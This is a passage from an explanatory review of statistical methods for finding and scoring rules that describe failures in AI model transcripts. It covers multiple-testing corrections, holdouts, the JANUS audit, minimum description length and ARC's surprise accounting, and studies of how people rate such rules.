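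The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rules among those accepted. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with *i* × 0.05 divided by the number of rules. It accepts every rule up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than this threshold. In a search through 1,000 rules, the tiny rule would pass if at least seven other rules had p-values as small. The method suits an exploratory audit in which someone will follow up each finding, but it gives no assurance about any particular rule on the list. It assumes that the tests aren't related in certain ways. Webb recommends the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, a stricter variant without this assumption.

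A permutation test directly estimates the effect of the search. The analyst shuffles the target labels among the examples, rescores all the rules and records the lowest p-value. After, say, 1,000 shuffles, the analyst sets the cutoff at the value that only 5% of these lowest p-values fall below. Shuffling preserves the overlap between rules. If 500 of the 1,000 rules cover nearly the same transcripts, together they lower the cutoff little more than one rule would, whereas the Bonferroni correction counts all 500.

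The choice of correction method can make a large difference. Liu and colleagues planted one rule in each of 100 artificial datasets of 2,000 records. Each rule covered 400 records and had a precision of 60%, against a base rate of 50%. The permutation test found the rule in almost every dataset, but the Bonferroni correction found it in only 44. No correction method found the rule when its precision was 55%, and all of them did at 70%. With no correction, the search always found the planted rule but also reported false ones in every dataset.

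The permutation test could take tens of times longer than Bonferroni. When the planted rule's precision was 70%, the test also reported at least one false rule in half the datasets, far above the intended 5%, although the average number of false rules was only about one. Liu and colleagues suggest that planting a strong rule may have distorted the rest of the data. Hämäläinen and Webb add that it isn't always clear what to shuffle, and that different choices can lead to quite different conclusions about the same pattern.

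### Checking rules on data kept out of the search

A holdout is data that the search never uses. In Webb's version, a program finds candidate rules in one half of the data and then tests them on the other half. The correction then depends only on the number of candidates, not on how many rules the program searched. If the auditor tests 100 candidates on the holdout, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05 divided by 100, or 0.0005. The Holm procedure gives the same guarantee but is slightly more lenient. It divides 0.05 by 100 for the smallest p-value, by 99 for the next and so on, until a rule fails.

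A holdout test also works when a person or a language model reads a set of failures and proposes an explanation, even though no one can count how many other explanations they implicitly rejected. The test remains valid as long as nobody uses the held-out examples to revise the explanation.

The drawback is that each stage has only half the data. About 50% of the time, the tiny rule's two transcripts fall in the same half, leaving no evidence for the rule in the other. If they fall in different halves, the holdout contains one harmful transcript that meets the condition. The p-value is then 0.02, which is too high to pass the test with even three candidates. The narrow rule would have about five transcripts in the holdout and a p-value near 3 in a billion, low enough to pass with many thousands of candidates.

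Webb and the team of Liu and colleagues reached different conclusions about the power of holdouts, meaning the chance that a genuine rule passes. In Webb's retail data, with up to five items per condition, the holdout accepted 101 rules while the Bonferroni correction accepted 51. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the holdout had the lowest power of the three approaches, though it also produced the fewest false reports. The size of the search probably explains much of the difference. Webb found that holdouts did relatively better as the number of possible rules grew, because Bonferroni's cutoff became extremely small. When the search is small, halving the data can reduce power more than the milder correction increases it.

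A holdout also can't recover a rule that the first stage missed. Across Webb's real datasets, the full-data test accepted 16,238 rules, and the holdout test didn't confirm 2,554 of them. These counts include a rule once for each limit on condition length at which it appeared. In 2,021 of the 2,554 unconfirmed cases, the rule had never become a candidate, mostly because it had too little support in the smaller sample.

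### Significance is not importance

Passing these tests shows only that a rule is unlikely to be luck. The broad rule's p-value is more than 80 orders of magnitude smaller than the narrow rule's because the broad rule is based on 1,500 transcripts, yet 88% of the transcripts it covers are harmless. Hämäläinen (2014), in *Assessing the statistical significance of association rules*, explains that significance depends on both how common and how strong an association is, so a rarer association can still be significant if it is stronger.

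In a large dataset almost any real difference becomes significant, as it did for the earlier rule with a precision of 2.2%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend both a corrected test, which removes rules that could easily be luck, and a minimum precision, which removes rules too weak to matter. Only people who know the subject can set that minimum, and it shouldn't change with the size of the sample. The auditor could use a corrected test to discard the tiny rule, then choose among the other three by how harmful missed cases and false alarms are.

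### JANUS, an audit with decoys

Repantis and colleagues' JANUS procedure uses both a chance comparison and a holdout to decide which patterns in a model's errors to report. They ran three audits with it, including the audit of Claude Haiku 4.5 on linked tables described in the first section.

The auditor first lists yes/no properties of the questions, such as "needs three lookups", without looking at the errors in the audit data. JANUS splits the questions into a discovery half and a holdout half. In the discovery half, it computes what the paper calls a property's "lift", the error rate on questions with the property minus the rate on questions without it. JANUS then makes decoys by randomly shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions. A decoy applies to as many questions as the original property, but any link between it and the errors is luck.

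JANUS uses the decoys to set a threshold for how large a property's difference must be. Suppose there are ten real properties and 200 decoys, and 12 decoys reach a given threshold. That is 6% of the decoys, so about 0.6 of the ten real properties should reach it by luck. If six real properties reach it, the estimated share of false findings is 0.6/6, or 10%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%. Each property that passes must then show a difference of at least ten percentage points on the holdout, in the same direction as before.

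On the linked tables, JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of them involved long chains of lookups, either alone or combined with another difficulty, so they describe one underlying problem. The sixth was that the model made fewer errors when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables, with an error rate of 22.5% compared with 50%. When Repantis and colleagues split the same results in 200 other ways, JANUS confirmed the basic long-chain property every time, but the row-position property only 144 times.

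JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks: MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts. SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates, returned such groups on both, including one on LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate.

A separate analysis of the LongBench results shows how much a search can inflate differences. Of 34 properties, 20 had a difference of at least ten points in the discovery half. Only one of these differences was larger than those of 95% of the decoys, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout.

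Standard tests gave similar results. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg method selected the same six properties on the linked tables and none on the benchmarks. Only four of the six had p-values of 0.05 or less when tested one at a time. The method's cutoff for the sixth-smallest of ten p-values is 6 × 0.10/10, or 0.06, so the other two properties must have had p-values between 0.05 and 0.06. The evidence for those two in the discovery data was therefore borderline, although both also passed the holdout test.

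Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times to count the procedure's false reports, since any pattern found in the shuffled errors was false. They also measured its power, or how often it detects a real pattern, by simulating data in which one property raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%.

| | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
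| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Decoys | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Properties confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false report, Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance of confirming a real 15-point difference, JANUS | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| Difference needed for about 80% power, JANUS | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

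JANUS made more false reports than Benjamini–Hochberg in all three settings. The gap was largest on LongBench, where JANUS had few decoys for the number of properties. There, it selected at least one false property 23% of the time before the holdout check. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a real property passes whenever its difference is larger than every decoy's. If all 141 were independent and equally likely to have the largest difference, at least one real property would pass 41/141, or 29%, of the time. Using 1,000 decoys reduced false selections to about 10% and false reports after the holdout to 3.7%. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that decoys are better than standard tests, and these results give an auditor no reason to prefer decoys when an exact test is available.

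### What a small audit can miss

The low power matters more for interpreting the two empty results. On LongBench, a property would have to raise the error rate from 40% to about 86% before JANUS would usually confirm it. In these simulations, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points only 3.8% of the time, less often than it reported a false pattern when none existed (8.5%). An audit of this size can therefore find nothing even when the model has quite serious weaknesses.

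Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout questions an audit needs. If half the questions have a property that raises the error rate from 40% to 55%, the holdout needs about 280 questions to give the property an 80% chance of passing the check. The holdouts in these audits have 60 to 80. If only a tenth of the questions have the property, the number needed rises to about 780. These figures leave out the discovery stage, which the property must also pass.

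Adding questions doesn't help detect differences below the ten-point minimum. In a large enough holdout, a true difference of eight points will almost always measure below ten, so JANUS will reject it. An auditor who cares about an eight-point difference has to lower the minimum before collecting the data. Hämäläinen and Webb note that analysts too often skip calculating power. Without that calculation, readers of an audit that finds nothing can't tell how large a problem it could have missed.

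## How should a set of rules be scored as a whole?

The six properties that JANUS confirmed on the linked tables amounted to only about two separate findings. Scores for single rules ignore which examples the other rules cover, so they can't prevent this repetition.

Searching through combinations of conditions makes the repetition much worse. Suppose ten irrelevant conditions, such as "is in English" or "has more than 50 words", are true of all 200 transcripts that the auditor's middle rule covers. The rule covers the same 200 transcripts whichever of the ten are added, so 1,024 versions of it have the same counts and the same score on every measure discussed so far. Under F1 they all tie for first place, and the broad rule ranks 1,025th at best. Proença and colleagues point out that real searches produce the same kind of repetition.

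A program can remove exact duplicates by keeping only the shortest description of each set of examples. Near duplicates have slightly different counts, so the program also needs a test for whether the difference matters.

### Testing each added condition

Hämäläinen and Webb illustrate the problem with an invented database of 1,000 patients, 30% of whom have heart disease.

| Condition | Target | Patients covered | Precision |
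|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | heart disease | 300 | 40% |
| Smoking and stress | heart disease | 200 | 50% |
| Smoking and coffee | heart disease | 240 | 40% |
| Smoking and sports | heart disease | 60 | 33% |
| Sports | no heart disease | 500 | 80% |
| Sports and female | no heart disease | 251 | 81% |

All six rules do better than the base rate, which is 30% for heart disease and 70% for its absence. But adding coffee to the rule about smoking doesn't improve it, and adding sports makes it weaker. The two longer rules do better than chance only because they include smoking.

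A rule is "productive" if its precision is higher than that of every shorter rule made by dropping some of its conditions. The coffee rule and the rule about smokers who play sports are not productive. The rule about smoking and stress is, because its precision is higher than the 40% for smoking alone and the 30% for stress alone. Some programs also require a minimum improvement over the best of the shorter rules.

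The last rule in the table is productive too, but only by about one percentage point. An analyst can check whether this gain could be luck by applying Fisher's exact test to the 500 people who play sports. Of the 251 women among them, 203 have no heart disease, compared with 197 of the 249 men. The p-value is about 0.35, so there is no good reason to keep "female" in the rule.

Such extra conditions can do harm. Hämäläinen and Webb give the hypothetical example of a group of genes that causes a disease. A search will also find many rules that add an irrelevant gene to the group, and a doctor who acted on one of them might give preventive care only to patients who also carry the extra gene.

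The evidence for the auditor's narrow rule is weaker under this test. Suppose the rule is the middle rule with one more condition, so that its ten transcripts are among the middle rule's 200. Its p-value was 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ against the whole collection, but it is 0.005 against the middle rule, because 60% of the middle rule's transcripts are harmful anyway. After a Bonferroni correction, that result is no longer significant if the search tried ten or more extra conditions.

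The value of an extra condition also depends on the purpose of the rule. In another example from Hämäläinen and Webb, 55 of 60 red apples are sweet and all 40 green ones are bitter. The rule "red apples are sweet" has a precision of 92%. Adding "big" raises it to 100%, because all 40 big red apples are sweet. Someone choosing apples for guests should keep the extra condition, but someone sorting the whole crop should drop it, because it would put 15 sweet apples among the bitter ones.

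For the sorting task, Hämäläinen and Webb compare the two improvements and prefer the more significant one. Adding "big" improves the prediction of sweetness with a p-value of about 0.003, while leaving it out improves the prediction of bitterness with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Explaining a neuron is more like the sorting task if the explanation has to account for when the neuron is inactive as well as when it is active.

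These tests compare a rule only with shorter versions of itself, so "mentions a deadline" and "contains the word 'urgent'" could both pass even if they cover nearly the same transcripts.

### Discounting what other rules cover

The covering programs described earlier avoid this repetition by removing the examples that each new rule covers, which changes the data used to score later rules. Once the auditor's program has removed the middle rule's 200 transcripts, 80 harmful and 9,720 harmless ones remain. Under WRAcc, covering one more harmful transcript now offsets covering about 122 more harmless ones, up from 49, so the measure favours even broader rules in the second round. Fürnkranz and Flach point out that a cost-weighted difference keeps the same trade-off whatever the mix of examples.

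Some programs remove only the target examples that a rule covers, so the next rule loses points for false alarms that an earlier rule already caused. Fürnkranz and Flach consider it cleaner to remove all covered examples, though they expect little practical difference.

A gentler method is to reduce an example's weight each time a rule covers it. CN2-SD, a version of CN2 for subgroup discovery, offers this as an option. Another program, DSSD, collects a large pool of good subgroups and then selects from it with a penalty for overlap. *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2020) reports that DSSD's results depend strongly on settings the user has to choose.

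*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju et al., 2016) scores the complete set instead of building it rule by rule. The score improves when the set has fewer rules, fewer conditions and less overlap between rules. It also improves when rules cover fewer examples wrongly and when more examples have at least one rule that covers them correctly. Each part has its own weight, so someone has to decide how many more wrongly covered examples to accept in exchange for one fewer condition.

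### Counting everything in bits

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, avoids separate weights by measuring both the rules and the labels in bits. Suppose two people have the auditor's 10,000 transcripts, but only one knows which are harmful. That person has to send the labels to the other in as short a message as possible, and may begin the message with some rules. The best set of rules is the one that makes the whole message shortest, including the rules themselves.

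An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event of probability *p*. With no rules, each harmful label has a probability of 2% and takes 5.64 bits, while each harmless label takes 0.029 bits. The 200 harmful labels take 1,129 bits and the 9,800 harmless labels take 286 bits, for a total of 1,414 bits after rounding.

Now the sender states the middle rule first. Among the 200 transcripts it covers, 60% are harmful, so a harmful label takes 0.74 bits, a harmless one takes 1.32, and all 200 take 194. Among the other 9,800 transcripts, the harmful rate falls to 0.8%, and their labels take 670 bits. Together the labels take 864 bits instead of 1,414, a reduction of 550. The same calculation gives a reduction of 417 bits for the broad rule, 57 for the narrow one and 11 for the tiny one.

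The sender also has to pay for the rule. Proença and colleagues work through an example from data on 197 cars with 17 variables, in which the rule picks out heavy cars that travel at most 8 kilometres per litre in the city. The message has to specify each choice that went into the rule:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The list has one rule | 1.52 |
| The rule has two conditions | 2.52 |
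| Which two of the 17 variables | 7.09 |
| Which of three weight classes | 1.59 |
| Fuel consumption has one limit, not two | 0.77 |
| Which limit, and in which direction | 2.59 |
| Total | 16.08 |

Using 16 bits to encode a rule amounts to picking it from about 69,000 equally likely ones. Rules with more conditions have more alternatives and therefore take more bits, so this part of the message also corrects for the size of the search.

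Proença and colleagues use this principle to find subgroup lists, which have the form "if the first condition holds, expect this rate; otherwise, if the second holds, expect that one", and so on. For examples that no rule covers, the list always uses the overall rate, which is 2% for the auditor, even if the actual rate among them is lower. A list built for prediction would adjust this last rate to fit those examples, but a subgroup list keeps it fixed because each subgroup is meant to describe a departure from the overall rate.

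The next table shows the results of applying their scheme to the auditor's rules one at a time. We assume that each rule takes 16 bits to state, and add a few bits because the receiver doesn't know in advance the harmful rate among the cases the rule covers.

| | Tiny | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved if the rate outside the rule adjusts | 11 | 57 | 550 | 417 |
| Bits saved if that rate stays at 2% | 11 | 56 | 485 | 260 |
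| Cost of the unknown rate inside the rule | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Net saving with the outside rate at 2% | −6 | 38 | 465 | 239 |
| Net saving per covered transcript | −3.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The tiny rule takes more bits to state than it saves, so it doesn't belong in the list. If the auditor had chosen it from 1,000 equally likely rules, stating it would take about 10 bits, which is about as many as it saves. The Bonferroni correction was stricter and rejected it after any search through more than 125 rules. The broad rule loses the most value when the outside rate stays at 2%, because much of that value came from showing that the transcripts it leaves out are nearly all harmless.

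Counting bits also penalizes redundant rules. If the narrow rule's ten transcripts are among the 120 harmful ones that the middle rule covers, putting the narrow rule ahead of the middle one saves only about 8 more bits, fewer than the 18 needed to encode the narrow rule. If the two rules cover different transcripts, the narrow rule saves 56 bits and is worth including.

### What SSD++ finds

Finding the shortest message is too slow for most real datasets, so Proença and colleagues wrote a greedy covering program, SSD++. At each step it adds the subgroup that shortens the message most, and it stops when no candidate shortens it further.

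The program can rank candidates by total net saving or by net saving per covered example. The auditor's middle rule ranks first by total and the narrow rule ranks first per transcript, so choosing a ranking method still means choosing between precision and generality. The per-example method, which Proença and colleagues use by default, can also produce a list that doesn't give the shortest message. If the middle rule covers every transcript the narrow rule covers, the program would pick the narrow rule first and the middle rule second, although the middle rule alone gives a message about 10 bits shorter.

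Proença and colleagues compared SSD++ with other programs on 54 datasets. They scored each list by the number of bits it saved per example, before subtracting any penalties. On the 29 datasets with categories as targets, SSD++ had the best score on 14, only slightly ahead of ordinary sequential covering. It did much better on the 25 with numeric targets, where it came first on 22 according to the results table (the text gives 23). The numeric comparison favoured SSD++ because the score depends on how spread out the target values are, which the rival programs ignored.

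The comparison with simply taking the top-ranked subgroups shows the harm from redundancy most clearly, because both methods returned the same number of subgroups in nearly every case. On a chess dataset, the 17 top-ranked subgroups saved 0.25 bits per example, while the 17 from SSD++ saved 0.97. On a mushroom dataset, the 12 top-ranked subgroups saved 0.49 bits per example, while the 12 from SSD++ saved 1.00.

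In another test, Proença and colleagues built lists from half of each dataset and checked them on the other half. They compared SSD++ with versions of the same program that left out the penalty for the rules and for the unknown rates. One of the two SSD++ settings had the smallest gap between the halves in 86% of cases and the best fit to the new data in 77%. SSD++ always found the fewest subgroups. The penalty therefore seems to guard against chance patterns.

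Minimum description length doesn't guarantee a list that people would want to read. SSD++ returned 351 subgroups for a dataset of about 28,000 chess positions, because in a large dataset many rules can each shorten the description of the data by more than they lengthen the description of the list. The order of the list can also make individual rules misleading. In a list for 101 zoo animals, the fifth rule is that animals without feathers are mammals. This is true of all 41 animals that reach the rule, but only because earlier rules already covered fish, insects and other featherless animals that aren't mammals.

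Rules that cover different examples can still have similar descriptions. Proença and colleagues ran SSD++ on the exam grades of 12,412 engineering students in Colombia. Ranking by total saving gave seven subgroups, the first with 1,676 students, while ranking by saving per student gave 34, the first with only 39. Although no student counted in two subgroups, the first few of the 34 all described students with high grades from well-off families, with small variations.

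### How much depends on the code?

Proença and colleagues acknowledge that the coding of the rules is "the most subjective part" of the method. If the car dataset had 1,000 variables instead of 17, specifying two of them would take 19 bits instead of 7, even if the other 983 were irrelevant. Some increase is reasonable, since with more variables it is more likely that some rule will fit the data by chance. But the number of bits also depends on how someone happened to set up the data. The same group would take fewer bits to describe if the dataset already had a column for heavy cars with high fuel consumption.

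Fürnkranz and Flach found a more serious fault in the way the rule learner Foil limits the length of its rules. Foil compares the bits needed to state a rule with the bits needed to point out, one by one, the target examples that the rule covers. If a rule covers *a* of the target examples in a dataset of *N*, its allowance is

log₂ *N* + log₂ C(*N*, *a*),

where C counts combinations, as in Fisher's exact test. Foil rejects the rule if it takes more bits than this. The formula leaves out *b*, the number of non-target examples that the rule covers. When targets are no more common than non-targets, the allowance simply rises with *a*, so the limit amounts to a minimum recall that is higher for longer rules.

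When targets are common, the limit can make Foil reject a perfect rule. Fürnkranz and Flach use a dataset with 48 target and 20 non-target examples. A rule that covers all 48 targets and no non-targets is allowed 62.27 bits. A rule that covers 34 targets and all 20 non-targets is allowed 70.72 bits, because there are more ways to choose 34 examples out of 68 than to choose 48. If both rules take 65 bits to state, Foil rejects the perfect rule and keeps the bad one.

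Foil's limit is also very lenient towards the auditor's tiny rule. It allows the rule about 39 bits, and would allow the same number if the rule also covered 1,000 harmless transcripts. The fault is that Foil counts the bits for only part of the data. The full message has to encode every label, so a rule with many false alarms saves fewer bits.

This solves the problem with Foil but doesn't answer the general objection that another reasonable code could give a different result. Proença and colleagues reply that the code should build in as few assumptions as possible. They give options equal probability when they have no reason to prefer one, and when the rates of a categorical target are unknown, they use a code with the best worst-case guarantee.

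The amount of data matters too. Twelve extra bits would hardly affect the middle rule, which saves 485, but they would remove about a third of the narrow rule's net saving. If the auditor collected ten times as many transcripts in the same proportions, the savings would grow tenfold, but stating each rule would take the same number of bits. Rules kept under only one particular code therefore mostly have little evidence behind them, and an auditor can find them by repeating the calculation with another code.

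### Surprise accounting and compact proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, uses a related idea called surprise accounting to score explanations of a network's inner workings. These explanations are mathematical, not written in English. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the goal of verifying that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. The notes *ARC formal verification* list the two quantities in surprise accounting: the bits needed to specify the explanation, and how surprising the data remain given that explanation.

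ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads, or 256 bits. Suppose someone points out that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE if at least one of its two inputs is true. If those inputs were independent coin flips, the gate would output TRUE three quarters of the time, and the remaining surprise would be 106 bits. Each further step is worth adding only if it reduces the surprise by more bits than it takes to state the step.

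Choosing a model by description length would select a circuit that ignores its input and always returns TRUE, because that is the shortest description of the outputs. Surprise accounting instead keeps the original circuit and scores explanations of why it behaves as it does.

ARC also supported work that measured explanations by the length of a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks trained to pick the largest number in a list. Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but there are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the network works to handle many inputs at once, and usually gives a looser bound. With a better explanation, shortening the proof loosens the bound less.

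Small irregularities in the network, which no explanation accounts for, add up and loosen the bound. According to the same notes, ARC doubts that such guarantees will scale to large networks and has more hope for arguments that further evidence can overturn. These arguments can be shorter because they may assume, for example, that two quantities are independent unless someone shows otherwise, but they don't guarantee anything.

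The current goal of this research is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, according to the overview *Heuristic explanations*. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation wants to use such explanations to detect and address misalignment.

### The length of an English sentence

"Fires on pets" is three words long, but defining a pet in pixels would take a very long description. The sentence can be short because its interpreter, often a language model, already has the concept of a pet. Description length allows this kind of shared knowledge, just as the receiver in the car example already has the list of variables. But the score then depends on both the sentence and the interpreter. A different language model might classify different images as pets, which would give the same rule different coverage and precision.

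A word limit, such as the 20-word limit in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, is only a rough substitute for description length in bits. All rules within the limit count as equally simple, and the limit doesn't account for how much interpretation each word requires.

A closer equivalent would be to compute the rule's length in bits from the probability that a fixed language model gives to the sentence. If the model gave each word of a 12-word rule a probability of one in 16, the rule would take 48 bits. The auditor's narrow rule would then have a net saving of about 6 bits instead of 38. However, an unusual technical term would take more bits than a familiar phrase, even if it described the failures more exactly.

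The language model must also assign this probability without information about which transcripts are harmful. If it is given the ten harmful transcripts first, it may assign a high probability to a rule that fits them, and the rule would then have a short code. The receiver doesn't have those labels, so it couldn't decode the message. The short code would also cancel the correction for the search, since the model has in effect already done the searching.

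An auditor worried only that an explanation fits by chance can test it on held-out transcripts, without penalizing its length. To find repetition, the auditor can compare which transcripts each explanation matches, since two explanations with no words in common may still match the same transcripts.

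## Do high scores pick out the rules people find useful?

A test on held-out transcripts can show that a rule holds for new data, but not whether the auditor already knew the rule, would believe it or could act on it. *Are We Really Discovering “Interesting” Knowledge From Data?* (Freitas, 2006) gives the example of a search through census data that returned "men don't give birth". In a medical project, the user found only 220 of 29,050 rules interesting or unexpected. Rules with low precision can still be useful. In another project, senior doctors learned something new from rules that were right only 40–60% of the time.

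### Comparing scores with people's judgements

Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis*, compared 39 measures with one medical expert's opinions of rules that predicted how patients' hepatitis would develop. The expert labelled each rule from two rounds of mining as especially interesting, interesting, not understandable or not interesting. The expert gave one of the top two labels to 12 rules in the first round and eight in the second.

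Ohsaki and colleagues then used each measure's scores to assign the same number of each label as the expert had. If the expert had called three rules especially interesting, the measure's three highest-scoring rules got that label. The researchers ranked the measures by a weighted average of four kinds of agreement with the expert.

| Measure | Rank in first round | Rank in second round |
|---|---|---|
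| Recall | 1 | 9 |
| IoU | 2 | 9 |
| Chi-square | 3 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 14 | 3 |
| Precision | 19 | 37 |
| Credibility | 34 | 1 |

Credibility, which takes into account the number of examples behind a rule, went from near the bottom to the top. Even the best measures agreed only moderately with the expert. According to Freitas, the highest correlation was 0.48 in both rounds.

The expert's interests may have changed between rounds. Some first-round rules suggested that an important liver test might rise and fall over about three years, contrary to medical common sense, and some second-round rules supported this. An expert checking a hypothesis may value different rules from one still looking for ideas. But with so few highly rated rules, chance could also have changed the measures' results a lot.

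*Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken, 2005) used eight datasets, though again with only one user for each. The datasets covered topics including intensive care, university admissions and the census. Five learning programs produced between 232 and 20,253 rules per dataset, and each user scored nine of them from 1 (already known) to 3 (new). These were three rules each from the top, middle and bottom of an average ranking over 11 measures.

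Carvalho and colleagues counted a correlation between a measure and a user's scores as strong if it was at least 0.6, and 31 of the 88 correlations met that threshold. The next table shows the correlations for four familiar measures, with signs reversed so that a positive number means agreement with the user.

| Measure | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation | Strong correlations, out of 8 | Average rank among 11 measures |
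|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (phi) | 0.97 | −0.45 | 4 | 4.6 |
| WRAcc (leverage) | 0.95 | −0.19 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Lift | 0.87 | −0.28 | 4 | 5.5 |
| IoU | 0.93 | −0.41 | 2 | 6.1 |

Phi had the best average rank, but its lead over most other measures was small compared with the variation between datasets. Of the 31 strong correlations, 26 came from three datasets, all about university students or applicants. Each of the other five datasets had only one strong correlation, usually for a different measure.

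With only nine rules, a measure unrelated to a user's interests would also reach a correlation of 0.6 by chance about 4% of the time, or roughly four times in 88. One measure had a perfect correlation in two datasets, but each correlation was based on only two rules, and any two rules with different scores give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

Freitas reports that a later experiment with 45 users, five for each of nine datasets, found considerably lower correlations overall. Combining measures may work better than choosing one. Abe and colleagues trained programs to predict an expert's labels from 39 measures, and the best was right 81.6% of the time. How good that is depends on how often the expert used the most common label. Different learning algorithms relied on different measures.

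### Recovering planted patterns

Another way to test measures is to hide known patterns in artificial data and see which measures find them. Zimmermann did this with shopping baskets in *Objectively evaluating condensed representations and interestingness measures for frequent itemset mining*. A generator filled each basket from a fixed list of item groups, averaging four items each. Zimmermann then searched for items that often occurred together and compared the results with the list. Most of the measures scored a set of items by the weakest rule that predicted one item from the rest.

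With 100 planted groups, the search returned almost 10,000 sets. Most were fragments of the planted groups, and the measures couldn't filter them out because the associations were real. If shoppers always buy bread, butter, milk and jam together, they also always buy bread and jam together. For most measures, the 50 highest-scoring sets were fragments and overlaps, not the full groups.

Removing redundant sets first helped a lot. Zimmermann kept only the few hundred "closed" sets, those to which no item can be added without losing some baskets. Precision then did best, which surprised Zimmermann. Its top 50 sets were mainly planted groups and their overlaps. A stricter filter, which kept only the largest frequent sets, worked well with 100 planted groups but returned mostly spurious sets with ten. With only ten groups, the same ones often appeared together in a basket, and the search returned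 their combinations as patterns.

These were easy conditions, since the generator always used whole groups and added no noise. Zimmermann expects the measures to do worse on real data.

In *Interestingness Measures for Classification Rule Mining*, Changpetch and Lin planted rules that determine a yes/no outcome in data containing every combination of six or ten yes/no variables. For each of 27 measures, they counted how many of the top-ranked rules they needed to reproduce the outcome correctly. No measure was best in all four scenarios, but they recommend trying both precision and lift, which complemented each other.

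Precision and lift can disagree here because some rules predict "yes" and others "no". In one scenario the outcome is "yes" in five eighths of cases, so a perfect rule for "yes" has a lift of 1.6 and a perfect rule for "no" has a lift of 2.67. Both rules have a precision of 1, but lift ranks the "no" rule higher. The data had no noise here either, and Changpetch and Lin had to leave out conviction, the odds ratio and eight other measures that divided by zero or gave constant values.

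### What the user already believes

Planted patterns show whether a measure finds true rules, but a true rule may be one the user already knows. In the 1990s, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin proposed that a rule is interesting to a particular user if it contradicts that user's beliefs or if the user can act on it.

A rule with higher precision is not always more useful. McGarry (2005), in *A survey of interestingness measures for knowledge discovery*, illustrates this with a possibly apocryphal story about Wal-Mart. In it, the company found that people who bought nappies often bought beer too, so it moved beer to the ends of the baby aisles and sold more. A rule that people who buy nappies also buy baby food might have higher precision, but it would surprise nobody and give the shop nothing to act on.

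A program can look for surprising rules if the user first writes down some beliefs. In an example from Freitas, a lender believes that people with high salaries and a good education are good credit risks. The program finds that people who earn over £50,000, have a degree and have a mortgage are bad risks. It flags this rule because its conditions resemble those in the lender's belief but its prediction is the opposite.

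De Bie developed an information-theoretic version, and Zimmermann describes how it can filter patterns. The analyst specifies some known facts, such as how common each item is and how many items each basket holds, and builds the maximum entropy model, which is the most random model consistent with those facts. Datasets drawn from this model show what someone who knew only those facts would expect. If a pattern appears often in these datasets, it is unsurprising, and the analyst discards it.

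The auditor's middle rule shows how much beliefs can matter. For someone who expects 2% of transcripts to be harmful everywhere, learning the true rate among the rule's 200 transcripts saves 485 bits, as calculated in the previous section. For someone who already expected half of those 200 to be harmful, it saves only about 6 bits, even though the rule is equally true for both people.

However, a surprising pattern isn't necessarily a good one. In Zimmermann's experiment, the maximum entropy filter let through many spurious sets that combined all or part of a planted group with unrelated items. These sets were still more common than the model predicted.

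The main practical obstacle is getting users to state their beliefs. Carvalho and colleagues call this very time-consuming, and the result applies to only one user and one subject. Ohsaki and colleagues say that such measures depend on users being able to say clearly what interests them, and won't reveal anything completely unexpected. Beliefs also change as people read the rules, so a list written at the start soon goes out of date.

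Some programs estimate the user's beliefs from the data instead, on the assumption that people know the general rules in their field but not the exceptions. For example, Freitas cites an analysis of car accidents in which people who wore seat belts generally escaped injury, but children who wore them did not. Freitas also warns that in most papers on such methods, users are never asked whether the rules surprised them.

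### Are shorter rules more convincing?

The scores in the previous section penalise long rules, and many researchers assume that people find short rules easier to accept. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested this assumption in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. Their experiments measured plausibility, which they define as how likely people are to accept a rule. They distinguish it from comprehensibility (whether people make few mistakes when applying the rule) and justifiability (whether the rule fits what people already know).

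In one study, 390 online workers made almost 3,000 judgements about rules on mushrooms, traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, and films. In the first experiment, workers saw a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of examples, and chose the more plausible one. They tended to prefer longer rules for mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference) and for cities (0.20). For traffic and films, length made no clear difference.

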